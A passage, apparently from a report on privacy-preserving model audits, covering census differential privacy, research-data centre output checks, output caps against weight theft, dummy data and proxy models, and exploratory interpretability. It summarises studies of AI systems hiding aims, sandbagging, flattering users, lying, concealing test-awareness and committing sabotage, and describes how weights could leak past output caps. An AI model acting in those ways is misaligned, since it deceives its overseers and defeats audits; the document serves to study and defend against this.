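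In the October 2019 test version, ε was 4 for data on people and 2 for data on housing. Users complained that the results were too inaccurate, and the bureau raised the values to 17 and 2.5 for the redistricting data it published in August 2021. After it released a second, more detailed file in 2023, the combined ε for the two files was 53.

An ε of 17 allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 24 million. In the bank example, the neighbour could go from 50% to near certainty about Maria without breaching the limit. The real risk is probably far lower, because the bureau divided the budget among many tables and levels of geography, and an attacker would have to exploit nearly all of them. But the National Academies found it unclear whether budgets this large provide much actual protection. Abowd and colleagues reply that the new system defeated their reconstruction attack, which is useful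 evidence, but only about one kind of attack. A custodian could test a rule-based system in the same way, so at this level of ε the assurance comes mainly from testing rather than from the formal guarantee.

The effects on accuracy depended on the size of the area:

- **Redistricting.** The bureau adjusted the noise so that, in areas with more than 500 people, the largest demographic group's share would be within 5 percentage points of the collected value 95% of the time. Alabama sued to stop the new method, but the case ended without blocking it, and mapmakers across the country used the data.
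- **Small areas.** Some blocks had residents but only vacant homes, and others had less than one person per household. These errors arose because the algorithm processed people and housing separately.
- **Detail and timing.** The main demographic file had 36 tables at block level, compared with 73 in 2010, and appeared more than three years after census day.
- **Quality measures.** The bureau published figures on how it had counted each neighbourhood with ε = 3. Three percentages that should have added up to roughly 100 often came nowhere near it.

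One study that the National Academies cite found the final data about as accurate as swapped data. The study estimated that the errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The National Academies blame many of the problems on the bureau's late decision to adopt an untested method without a backup plan. The episode is therefore better evidence against rushing differential privacy into a census than against the method itself.

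### The ban and the 2030 census

The Census Bureau had planned to compare a wide range of methods for the 2030 census. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten candidates for protecting block populations, including rounding, suppression, swapping and formally private noise. One of the program's principles was to track the cumulative risk from everything the bureau publishes.

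The Commerce Department's June 2026 order ended that comparison. Under the department's rules, statisticians must first try coarsening (rounding figures, merging groups or publishing ranges) and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so it can't return to its 2010 method either. It plans to release a trial product in mid-2027, and Hart reports that it will use public comments to make decisions in 2028. The bureau has not yet said how it will measure disclosure risk without formal privacy accounting.

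The department says that indiscriminate use of noise undermined confidence in its statistics. Bureau leaders also argue that users can see and allow for coarsening and suppression more easily than noise. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce detail and probably make the data unusable for most political mapmakers (Connecticut Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). He has a stake in the system that the order banned, but some critics of that system share his concern. The Association of Public Data Users points out in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures could be hard to publish. It adds that noise often gives more accurate data than rounding.

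A new administration could revoke the order before the census. The order also doesn't make reconstruction harder. If the bureau keeps its tables accurate and still has to protect the people in them, it will have to publish fewer tables or less detailed ones.

### Why research centres keep their checkers

A census office knows in advance which tables it will publish. The UK's Office for National Statistics tested differentially private noise on death records and concluded that it works best for a limited set of results chosen ahead of time. Researchers rarely know in advance which analyses they will need. An economist may run hundreds of regressions before settling on one. Strictly speaking, each would use some of the privacy budget, even if she never exported the results, because seeing them influenced her choice. Once researchers have used up a dataset's budget, later researchers can get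 no further results from it.

Adding noise also works poorly for some statistics. For example, if a statistician averages the incomes of 1,000 taxpayers and counts incomes above $1 million as $1 million, one person could change the average by up to $1,000. At ε = 0.1, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about $14,000. Under a minimum-count rule, the statistician would get the exact average. Lowering the ceiling on incomes would reduce the noise, but it would distort any study of the rich. For a complicated regression, working out how much one person could change the result may be a research project in itself.

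Research centres also know who their users are, so they can accept a risk from an accredited economist that they wouldn't accept from an unknown internet user. This makes rules and human checkers a reasonable choice for them, despite the attacks that get past both.

Software can do the routine part of the checking. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a set of free tools from a British project. A researcher writes her analysis in a familiar programming language but uses SACRO's version of the command for a table or regression. The tool calculates the result and tests it against limits the research centre has set, such as a minimum count or a dominance rule. It then labels the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. The researcher can suppress the unsafe cells, or request an exception and explain why she needs it. The checker sees the result, the tests and her explanation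 together.

SACRO saves the checker from recalculating counts. It also lets the researcher fix mistakes before submitting anything, including the rounding and redaction errors behind about half of OpenSAFELY's refusals. But it covers only certain commands, and a person still has to consider whether a table reveals confidential information when combined with last year's.

An AI developer could offer auditors a similar library whose commands would automatically record the evidence a reviewer needs, such as which layers a program read. Auditors then could not misreport that evidence by accident.

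### What differential privacy can protect in an audit

Differential privacy is well suited to protecting the people whose data an audit uses. LinkedIn relied on it when outside researchers studied its feed. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes a more thorough audit, in which the auditor can test the ranking algorithm on content she chooses.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a social network shows a job advert to equally suitable men and women. She sends the platform the advert and a list of users whose sex she knows. The platform uses its algorithm to estimate the advert's relevance to each user, adds noise to the scores and returns them. She compares the scores for men and women. For one measure of fairness, Imana and colleagues calculate that she would need about four times as many users as she would without the noise, and never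 more than 6.34 times as many. A platform would still have to be willing to build this system, but a large one could easily supply the extra users.

As at LinkedIn, the noise protects the users and not the algorithm. With four times as many users, the auditor learns as much about the algorithm's bias as she would from exact scores, so the platform protects the algorithm by withholding its code, training data and weights.

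Differential privacy may protect only some of what a developer wants to keep secret about its training data. It could let an auditor count the computer programs in the data while hiding whether any particular program was there. But the developer may want to hide the data's overall composition, such as the share that is code, and differential privacy is designed to allow the release of such totals.

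A privacy budget works even less well for the weights. If each weight is treated as one record, the limit on the ratio between the probabilities of a result under two models weakens from e^ε when they differ in one weight to e^(kε) when they differ in k. With ε = 0.001 for each weight, two models that differ in a million weights could give results whose probabilities differ by a factor of e^1000, which is effectively no limit. A thief also doesn't need the exact value of any weight, since a model can run on rounded ones.

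The developer could instead protect its secrets by treating the whole model as one record, but this would make the audit worthless. The inequality would then apply to any two models, including an honest one and a deceptive one. With ε = 0.1, a test that flagged the deceptive model half the time would also have to flag the honest one at least 45% of the time.

### A cap on the total output

The closest substitute for a privacy budget is a limit on how much information leaves the environment. A file of b bits can take only 2^b different forms, so it can distinguish between at most 2^b possible models, whatever program the auditor wrote to produce it. The limit therefore holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. File sizes also add up across requests, as privacy losses do.

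GLM-5.1, the open model that Pour Demain tested in an enclave, has about 744 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 744 gigabytes. If the governed exit let out one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about two years to remove them all. The table shows how the time changes with the daily cap. It assumes that each score takes 4 bytes and that activations come from one layer of width 4,096, at 2 bytes per number.

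| Daily cap | Time to remove 744 GB | Scores that fit in one day | Tokens whose activations fit in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 2 years | 250 million | 122,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 2,000 years | 250,000 | 122 |
| 1 kilobyte | 2 million years | 250 | None |

A daily cap of one gigabyte gives less protection than it appears to. A thief who stored each weight in 4 bits would need only a year to copy the whole model. Ten auditors with separate caps could together remove the 8-bit version in under 11 weeks, so the developer would have to set one cap for all of them. A thief might also want only part of the model. A single table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes up about 17 megabytes in 8-bit form, so a thief could remove 59 of them in a day.

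A cap of one megabyte avoids most of these problems. It would hardly affect an audit that reports scores, but it would severely limit an auditor who wanted to export activations. This is another reason to keep activations on the developer's machines and let the auditor's program process them there.

A cap loose enough to be useful can't protect a small secret such as the width of a layer. A width of 4,096 takes only 13 bits to express, and even an error message or a job's running time could reveal that much. The developer therefore still needs rules about content and a reviewer who understands them.

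Anthropic already uses the size of its models to help protect them from theft. When it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold model weights. It hoped eventually to make these limits strict enough that a thief would struggle to remove a model before anyone noticed. The limits must allow for the company's normal work, but an audit system with its own outbound connection could have a much lower limit.

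The count also needs protection. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a draft by an independent inventor, describes a thief who uses up an allowance and then restores an earlier copy of the system, in which the counter is still below its limit. Das proposes storing the count where nobody can reset it to an earlier value and checking it before each release. The demonstration code stores the count in ordinary software, so the hardware protection has not been built yet.

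Hart argues that Census Bureau staff long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it was a policy decision about how much risk to accept. Setting a cap on output is also a policy decision. A developer could say that a limit of one kilobyte a day protected its weights, but stealing them would already take 2,000 years at one megabyte a day. The stricter limit would mainly stop auditors from taking away the evidence behind their scores.

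## Writing analysis code with dummy data and small proxy models

An auditor may have to write a program that handles a model's activations correctly without ever seeing them. Economists and health researchers have the same problem with confidential records. They may wait days to learn that their program crashed, and they may never notice if it ran but miscounted.

Custodians leave most of the testing to researchers. IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*, a guide to a German remote-execution service, requires scripts to run exactly as submitted because staff do not correct errors. Custodians give researchers dummy data in place of the real records so they can test their scripts before submitting them.

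### Four stand-ins

| Stand-in | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An empty file with the right columns | Misspelled column names, wrong data types | Anything that goes wrong only when there are rows to process |
| Random dummy data | Most crashes in calculations, tables and charts | Missing or impossible values, and wrong assumptions about the population |
| Synthetic data that keep some real relationships | Some unsuitable statistical models | Relationships that the makers of the data left out |
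| A PySyft mock object | Wrong calls to the custodian's system | Any behaviour of the real object that the mock does not copy |

An empty file or random data is enough to catch syntax errors. LIS offers artificial sample files for this purpose and warns users not to draw substantive conclusions from them.

The quality of a PySyft mock depends on the owner who makes it. The mock can be a table of fake records or a piece of software, such as a fake chatbot that answers "Yes" to everything. Suppose an auditor's program counts every reply that doesn't begin with "Yes" as a "No". It would run without errors on the mock. On the real model, it would count each refusal to answer as a "No", and the auditor would see only the final percentage.

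### How OpenSAFELY makes fake patients

OpenSAFELY generates dummy data from the researcher's own description of her study. She writes a dataset definition in ehrQL, which states who belongs in the study and what she wants to know about each person. When she runs it on her own computer, ehrQL identifies the tables and conditions the definition uses and generates fake patients who satisfy it. According to OpenSAFELY's *How to use dummy data in an ehrQL dataset definition*, ehrQL generates ten patients by default, and the same command produces the real dataset inside the secure environment. She can also supply her own dummy data file, and ehrQL will check its column names, data types and categories.

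The invented patients' records are more consistent than real ones. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* gives the example of addresses. Dummy patients always move in before they move out, and do both during their lifetimes. A real record may show someone leaving an address before arriving, so a program that calculates the length of each stay would produce a negative number.

If a definition asks for the first diagnosis code in each patient's record, ehrQL generates codes that have the right format but may not exist. A program that then selects patients with diabetes will probably find none, so the rest of its diabetes analysis goes untested. The researcher can fix this by putting real codes in her own dummy tables.

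An older OpenSAFELY tool generated dummy data from researchers' descriptions of the data they expected. In OpenSAFELY's worked example, the researcher specifies that 99% of patients have a region on record and that those patients are split 30%, 20% and 50% among three regions. Because the dummy data are built from her assumptions, she can't use them to discover that the assumptions are wrong.

### A program that works only on fake patients

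Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of patients are obese, meaning that their body mass index (BMI) is 30 or more. Her dummy file has a plausible BMI for everyone. She writes two lines of Python:

```python
data["bmi_rounded"] = data["bmi"].round().astype(int)
share_obese = (data["bmi"] >= 30).mean()
```

Both lines run on the dummy file. On the real records, the line that rounds each BMI to a whole number crashes at the first patient with no recorded BMI. She doesn't need the rounded figures, so she deletes that line and resubmits.

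The job now succeeds and returns a wrong answer. Python treats the comparison "missing ≥ 30" as false, so the program counts every patient without a BMI as not obese. If 600 of 1,000 patients have a BMI on record and 180 of those are obese, it reports 18% instead of 30%. It would also count a patient with a BMI of 200, an impossible value that the Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* (2026) gives as an example of an error in GP records. A better version keeps only plausible values, which also removes the missing ones:

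```python
usable = data[data["bmi"].between(10, 80)]
share_obese = (usable["bmi"] >= 30).mean()
```

Even a figure of 30% could mislead, because doctors may be more likely to weigh patients who look overweight. Gaps like this are common. The Bennett Institute reports that one person in five has no ethnicity in their GP record, and that some records contain events dated after the patient's death.

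It advises researchers to begin with a job that only describes the data, reporting how many values are missing, what range the recorded values cover, and whether recording changed over time. Similarly, an AI auditor's first program could count cut-off transcripts, refusals, and activations that were not valid numbers, before she tried to detect any lies.

### How often jobs fail

OpenSAFELY's public logs show which requests failed. The counts below cover short periods, and a request counts as failed if any of its jobs failed.

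| Users | Dates | Finished requests | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 8–25 July 2022 | 25 | 9 |
| All users | 4–12 September 2025 | 23 | 11 |
| Bennett Institute | 8–16 June 2026 | 22 | 1 |

The 2025 figures come from OpenSAFELY's *Event log* and exclude a run on a test system. The 2026 figures come from its *Logs*, and the 2022 figures from a similar OpenSAFELY page. The institute's staff built the platform, and several of their 2026 requests were routine checks of the database, so their low failure rate is weak evidence of how often a newcomer's requests would fail.

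OpenSAFELY automatically tests code each time a researcher changes it, so many of the failed requests had probably already run on dummy data. The lists don't give causes, but the pages for individual requests sometimes do. One request took almost ten hours and failed because a job exceeded its memory limit of 128 gigabytes, which a test on ten fake patients would not have revealed. In another, the platform extracted the real dataset, but the researcher's script for checking it then crashed.

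A failure is a fairly small setback for an OpenSAFELY user, since she can rerun her code without asking anyone. It would be a much bigger setback for an auditor if the developer had to approve each new version.

### Synthetic census files and reruns on real records

Synthetic data resemble the real data more closely. The Census Bureau's best-known example, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, imitates a survey of income and benefits linked to tax and social security records. Statisticians fitted regression models to the real records and replaced every value with a random draw from the models' predictions. They did this several times so that users could measure how much uncertainty the process added.

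The U.S. Census Bureau reruns users' programs on the real records and returns the results after a confidentiality check, a process it calls validation. The bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* strongly urges researchers not to publish results without it. Validation is free and can take as little as seven business days, but the bureau accepts programs only twice a month, limits how much each project can validate, and sends back any program that produces an error.

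Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, ran the same analyses on the synthetic and real data. They work at the Census Bureau and had helped to run the validation service. For simple statistics such as medians and averages, the typical synthetic result differed from the real one by 8%. For regressions and other models, the difference was 24%, or 12% excluding one study of disability insurance.

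They also checked whether a researcher would have reached the same conclusion about each of 94 estimates:

| Conclusion from the synthetic data | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Same as from the real data | 59 |
| Missed a relationship in the real data | 31 |
| Found a relationship that the real data did not support | 2 |
| Found the opposite relationship | 2 |

Analyses of the synthetic file therefore seldom produced false findings, but they missed a third of the real ones. The file performed worst when researchers added outside data or followed the same person's earnings over time. The statisticians who made it did not have the outside data to model, and they had mostly modelled the level of people's earnings, not the changes from year to year. A synthetic file keeps the relationships its makers thought to include, so a researcher looking for something nobody expected is likely to miss it.

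Newer methods may do better. *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, by Freiman, Totty and Dajani, reports that a prototype preserved 90% of statistical conclusions, compared with 94% for the altered real responses that the Census Bureau already publishes. The June 2026 ban on noise covers synthetic data, so it could block the prototype's release.

Lars Vilhuber, who helped run the server on which researchers used these files until 2022, has a less favourable view of the data. He reports in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (2024) that about 300 people registered, but almost none of the published articles relied on the synthetic results. In six validation requests, the average overlap between the synthetic and real ranges of uncertainty varied from 10% to 87%, and a researcher could not have known in advance how large the overlap would be. Vilhuber concludes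 that the files were still "good enough" for writing code.

The code often failed even though the bureau's computers were set up much like the server. One cause was that researchers typed in numbers they had calculated from the synthetic file instead of having the program calculate them from the real data. For example, a program that divides people at an income of $31,000 because that was the synthetic median will divide the real population in the wrong place.

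Vilhuber recommends containers, which OpenSAFELY already uses, so that the custodian can confirm that a program runs from start to finish before running it on real data. A program in a container can still produce the same wrong number every time, so somebody has to read the code.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

An auditor can develop her code on a proxy model, a small or open model that stands in for the protected one. A proxy is far more realistic than random numbers because even a small language model processes text and produces activations. Llama 3.1, an open model family from Meta, shows how much changes with size. The last two rows give figures for an auditor who records 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, at two bytes per number.

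| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Width of each layer | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Activations from one layer | 12 GB | 25 GB |
| Activations from every layer | 393 GB | 1,966 GB |

The auditor can use the small model to test hooks, the pieces of code that copy or change activations when the model reaches a chosen layer. She can also check that her tables have compatible shapes and estimate how much memory the large model will need. She should test on at least two sizes, because a program that hard-codes 4,096, the length of the smaller Llama's activation vectors, will work on that model and crash on the larger one.

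Some errors appear only at full scale. If a large model runs on eight chips that divide some of a layer's internal values among them, a hook on one chip could record only an eighth of those values without producing an error. In a model with experts, a hook on one expert receives only the tokens that the model sends to that expert, which may be none for a short text. Testing the code on a proxy without experts would not reveal this problem.

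What the auditor learns about the small model is harder to carry over than her code:

- **Layers.** Layer 16 is halfway through the smaller Llama but only a fifth of the way through the larger one.
- **Probes.** A probe for the smaller model has 4,096 weights, so it can't even read activations that are 8,192 numbers long. Equal widths wouldn't solve this, because two models trained separately have no reason to use the same position in the list for the same information.
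- **Thresholds.** A score that flags 1% of honest replies on one model might flag 20% on another.
- **Steering.** If activations are larger in the big model, the same push may have no effect. If they are smaller, it may turn the output into nonsense.
- **Sparse features.** A dictionary entry that responds to flattery in the small model may correspond to several entries in the large one, or to none.

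Writing "layer 16" or "threshold 0.8" into the program repeats the mistake of the economists who typed in the synthetic median. The auditor should send a recipe for finding these values on the protected model:

1. Record activations at several depths.
2. Train a probe at each depth on one set of transcripts.
3. Use a second set to choose the best depth, and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of known honest replies.
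4. Measure its accuracy on a third set, and report only that.

The auditor could also translate the large model's activations into the small model's. If both models process the same texts, a regression can find the table of numbers that best predicts the small model's activations from the large one's. She could then apply her old probe to the translated activations. But she would need the large model's activations to fit the table, so she would have to do this on the developer's machines. If she has labelled transcripts, she might as well train a new probe there. Translation makes more sense for a sparse feature dictionary, which takes much more computing to train than a probe.

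Neither approach guarantees that the method will work. Goyal and colleagues found that lie probes became much less accurate on new kinds of lies even within the same model, so an auditor has little reason to assume that success on a small model will carry over to a large one. She can get some evidence beforehand by developing her method on a small open model, then running it once, without changes, on a larger one from the same family. If it fails there, she and the developer avoid a wasted approval.

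A small proxy model is least useful for studying the abilities that worry auditors most. If it can't plan a deception over many steps, a probe has no such plan to find, and a negative result is not evidence about a larger model that can.

### What a faithful mock gives away

The most accurate mock would be the real architecture filled with random weights. Testing code on it would expose nearly every error of shape, memory and routing, and nobody could use it to answer questions. But it would reveal the model's design. In a standard language model, each layer has roughly 12 × width² weights. A competitor who saw 80 layers of width 8,192 could estimate the model's size at 64 billion weights, close to the 70 billion of the larger Llama. If the mock also showed how many experts the model has and how many handle each token, the competitor could estimate how much computing each answer takes.

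A developer could instead publish mocks with false dimensions that change at every download. An auditor's program would then have to work for any number of layers and any width, as a good program should anyway. Auditors couldn't use these mocks to predict memory use, so the developer would have to set a memory limit and make the system process activations in batches that fit within it.

A standard interface could also hide the model's design from the auditor during the real run. The auditor would ask for activations "halfway through" the model, and the developer's system would translate this into a layer number. Trask and colleagues plan something similar for future tests, using software that waits to run a program's operations until the program reaches the real model.

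The interface would need a few restrictions. If an auditor could choose any depth, she could ask for 50%, 51%, 52% and so on, and count the layers by noticing when the results changed. Offering only ten fixed depths would prevent this. Ten would probably be enough for a lie probe, but not for following a calculation from one layer to the next. The system would also have to replace detailed error messages, such as "expected 8,192 numbers, received 4,096", with general ones such as "wrong shape", which would make failed programs harder to fix.

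An auditor's mock data can also reveal too much. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator can upload a mock of her test for the developer to write code against. If the sample questions are too realistic, the developer will learn what the test is about.

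## Whether exploratory interpretability can work through approval and review

Epidemiologists can often decide which tables to produce before they see any data. The Pharmacy First team, for example, could decide in advance to count consultations and check how many had a recorded condition. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, more often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one.

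Epidemiologists and economists also do exploratory work, and some run hundreds of regressions. But OpenSAFELY and the American research data centres let researchers see results before they are cleared, so researchers wait for clearance only on the results they want to take out. In stricter systems, such as the Bundesbank's, researchers see no results until staff have checked them. An auditor studying a model under such a system would have to wait after every experiment.

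### How the waiting adds up

If an investigation has n steps that depend on each other, each step takes time r to run, and a person reviews a share p of the results and takes time w over each, the total time is:

T = n(r + pw)

The table uses illustrative figures: 40 steps, five minutes to run each one and seven days for a review.

| Share of results that a person reviews | Total time |
|---|---|
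| All | 280 days |
| One in ten | 28 days |
| None | 3 hours 20 minutes |

These times are realistic for existing systems. OpenSAFELY's checkers answer most requests within seven days, and LISSY usually returns results in a couple of minutes. Users of the American centres should expect to wait six weeks for each release, so 40 releases would take more than four and a half years.

Real investigations of models are much shorter than 280 days. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. Four people working full time would use that up in a week, so one seven-day review would take as long as the whole investigation.

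The team judged only one of the five models correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two correctly. The team could examine the models' internals without asking anyone, so fast access doesn't guarantee a right answer.

### Finding an aim that nobody has named

In the best-known test of exploratory auditing, in 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models give recipes higher marks for containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

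The teams knew none of this, so they could not have listed "chocolate in recipes" in a research proposal, and asking the model directly was unlikely to help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists their methods as behavioural tests, interpretability tools and training data searches. Three of the four teams found the model's aim. The fourth could use the model only through an API and had no access to its training data.

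The losing team lacked both the model's internals and its training data, so its loss doesn't show that auditors need access to internals. According to Google DeepMind's account, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. An auditor could search that data by remote execution without access to activations, but she would still want to see the results of each search before choosing the next.

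*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

With an ordinary chat interface, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. It used a helper model to write many pieces of raw text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that used activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none matched the best text-based tools overall.

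One of the 14 behaviours shows how a clue from a model's internals can still guide an investigator's next step. Models with this behaviour criticised laws on AI but treated other regulation normally. In one group of these models, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. When it also had a sparse feature dictionary, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked the model about AI policy, compared its views on other kinds of regulation, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling, which forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, when a helper model wrote those words.

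These results are stronger evidence that auditors need to explore than that they need access to model internals. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. The hidden behaviours were planted by narrow training, which may make them easier to find than a problem that developed during ordinary training.

Some discoveries don't require a conversation with the model. *Diff Mining* compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On Marks's model, it produced a list of words that included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. An auditor who had never thought about recipes could send the Diff Mining code once and receive the clue about chocolate. But the choice of text still mattered, because words for colours appeared when the researchers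 used Spanish or multilingual text, matching a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour.

### What a fixed question needs

An auditor who already has a question may need little access to answer it. Goyal and colleagues studied three audits, including the ones on lies and on a classifier's unequal treatment of two groups. In each, they varied how many layers the auditor could see, how many queries she could make and how large a probe she could train, and measured how well the probe did with every combination.

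The remaining audit was meant to catch a developer that reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. For each input, the researchers chose a similar one that got the opposite answer with similar confidence, so the false report looked plausible. For detecting swapped responses and lies, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Audit | Models | Result from outputs alone | What access to internals added |
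|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | 1,650 small classifiers | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 0.50, however many queries the auditor made | About 0.19 on average |
| Lies | Four open language models | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.08 to 0.21, mostly from one layer |

In the audit of unequal treatment, more queries could replace access to the model's internals. This didn't work in the audit of swapped responses, where the auditor needed the classifier's numerical score and its hidden layers. The layer nearest the input helped there, probably because it retained information about the input that later layers had lost. In lie detection, one layer was enough for every model except Mistral's, where deeper layers kept giving the probe more information.

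More access could make a probe worse. On one kind of lie that was not in the training data, the probes performed best when they received only the text and a summary of its word probabilities, and performance fell when Goyal and colleagues added activations. With the extra numbers, the probes may have learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

All of these audits were simulations. Goyal and colleagues knew the correct answers and used them to train the probes. For the swapped responses, they trained on about 1,050 classifiers, with honest and false reports labelled. A real auditor would not have a thousand of a developer's models with every deception marked. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier models.

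More importantly for exploration, every audit began with a fixed question. Goyal and colleagues list the length of the audit and the freedom to choose queries adaptively as resources that future studies could vary. Their results are therefore compatible with the hidden-aim game. An auditor might need two weeks of broad access to discover that a model flatters reward models, but then need only a single layer or a set of prompts to check each new version for that behavior.

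### Approving the project once

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to approve a project and let the auditor choose her own experiments within it, as the American research data centres do with economists.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in worked somewhat similarly. OpenAI and the three researchers agreed on seven questions beforehand, which gave the work a clear scope. But the main risk of approving projects this way is that an investigator who finds a problem outside the agreed questions may have no right to pursue it.

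The wording of a project affects what the audit can find. A project called "Does the model have aims that its developer did not intend?" would have covered the chocolate, but one called "Does the model flatter its users?" could have missed it. For an exploratory audit, a developer could approve a broad purpose while limiting the model versions the auditor may use, the layers she may read, the tools she may combine and the length of her access.

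The developer would then accept that nobody had read most of the auditor's programs before they ran. A dishonest auditor could use an approved project as cover for collecting the model's weights, so the checks on what leaves the research environment would have to stop her.

### Free exploration inside the environment

Another option is to review only the results that leave the environment, as OpenSAFELY does. An auditor could then complete all 40 steps in the illustration in an afternoon and wait only once, for her final results to be reviewed.

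The risk is that an auditor could photograph results that nobody has checked. At two characters per weight, a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights would fill about 6,700 screens of 5,000 characters. A camera recording one new screen per second could capture it all in less than two hours.

A developer could prevent most of this by giving raw activations and weights OpenSAFELY's "highly sensitive" label, which would stop the auditor from viewing them. She could still look at scores, charts, the model's answers and the texts that activate a feature most strongly. She would lose little, because researchers rarely learn much from reading long lists of numbers.

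An auditor could also use an AI investigator to explore on her behalf. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator wrote 25,000 tokens per investigation, excluding tool outputs, but its final report contained only ten guesses. If it ran beside a protected model, it could choose its next step without waiting for anyone, and a reviewer would have only the ten guesses to read.

Such investigators are still unreliable. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that solved Marks's game in only 13% of attempts, because it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Three of the four human teams succeeded, which is a much higher rate, although four teams are too few for a precise comparison. A person could work with the investigator inside the environment. Anthropic had a person work with an investigator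 when it tested a light version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of them trained to commit sabotage.

### Automatic release of routine results

If the auditor can't work inside the environment, software could release her routine results immediately, as LISSY does. In the illustration, an automatic check that cleared nine out of ten results would shorten the investigation from 280 days to 28.

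Rounded scores are the best candidates for automatic clearance. Text is harder to clear this way, because software may fail to recognise a user's private message or a dangerous instruction. However, auditors need text for exploratory work. An auditor can learn from a score that something is odd about a model's recipes, but she would probably have to read a few to notice that they contain chocolate.

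With automatic release, the developer accepts the risk that software will pass a result that a person would have stopped, or will miss what several results reveal together. People could review a sample of the released results afterwards, but they could not undo a leak. Automatic release is therefore reasonable if the auditor only needs a few scores, but far too risky for activations.

Slow review would also hinder the audit less if the auditor could follow several leads at once. Ten investigators taking four steps each would finish in 28 days even if a person reviewed every result, but none could follow a clue past the fourth step, and the reviewers would still have to examine 40 results.

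### Exploring open models before confirming on closed ones

The auditor could explore on open models first, much as economists develop their analyses on the Census Bureau's synthetic records. Sheshadri and colleagues designed their tools on 12 of their models before testing the tools on the full set, and found that a tool could need several rounds of improvement before it was useful. An auditor could finish those rounds before asking a developer for anything.

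The auditor would accept two risks. Her method might not carry over to the closed model, and she might never look for a problem that only the closed model has. Sheshadri and colleagues found clear evidence of the first risk when they compared two ways of training models not to confess their hidden behaviours. Among models that had learned a behaviour by reading descriptions of it, tools that used the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after the weaker training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after the stronger training. Nobody knows which training a future closed model will resemble, so the auditor should bring several methods.

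The second risk is worse for exploratory work. She can learn how to search by studying an open model, but not what is hidden in a particular company's model. She would still need a period of free exploration on the closed model, with a prepared set of tools to shorten it.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Interpretability researchers are changing their tools quickly, so it is hard to decide now which tests a standard audit should include. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards directly useful problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly worked towards a full account of how models operate and now concentrates more on research that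 could help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so an auditor who reads only a model's written reasoning will miss more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Lindsey's team is finding it practical to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

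*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into text. The method uses two trained copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward for both. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

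*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about activations. One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had to identify each model's word from its activations.

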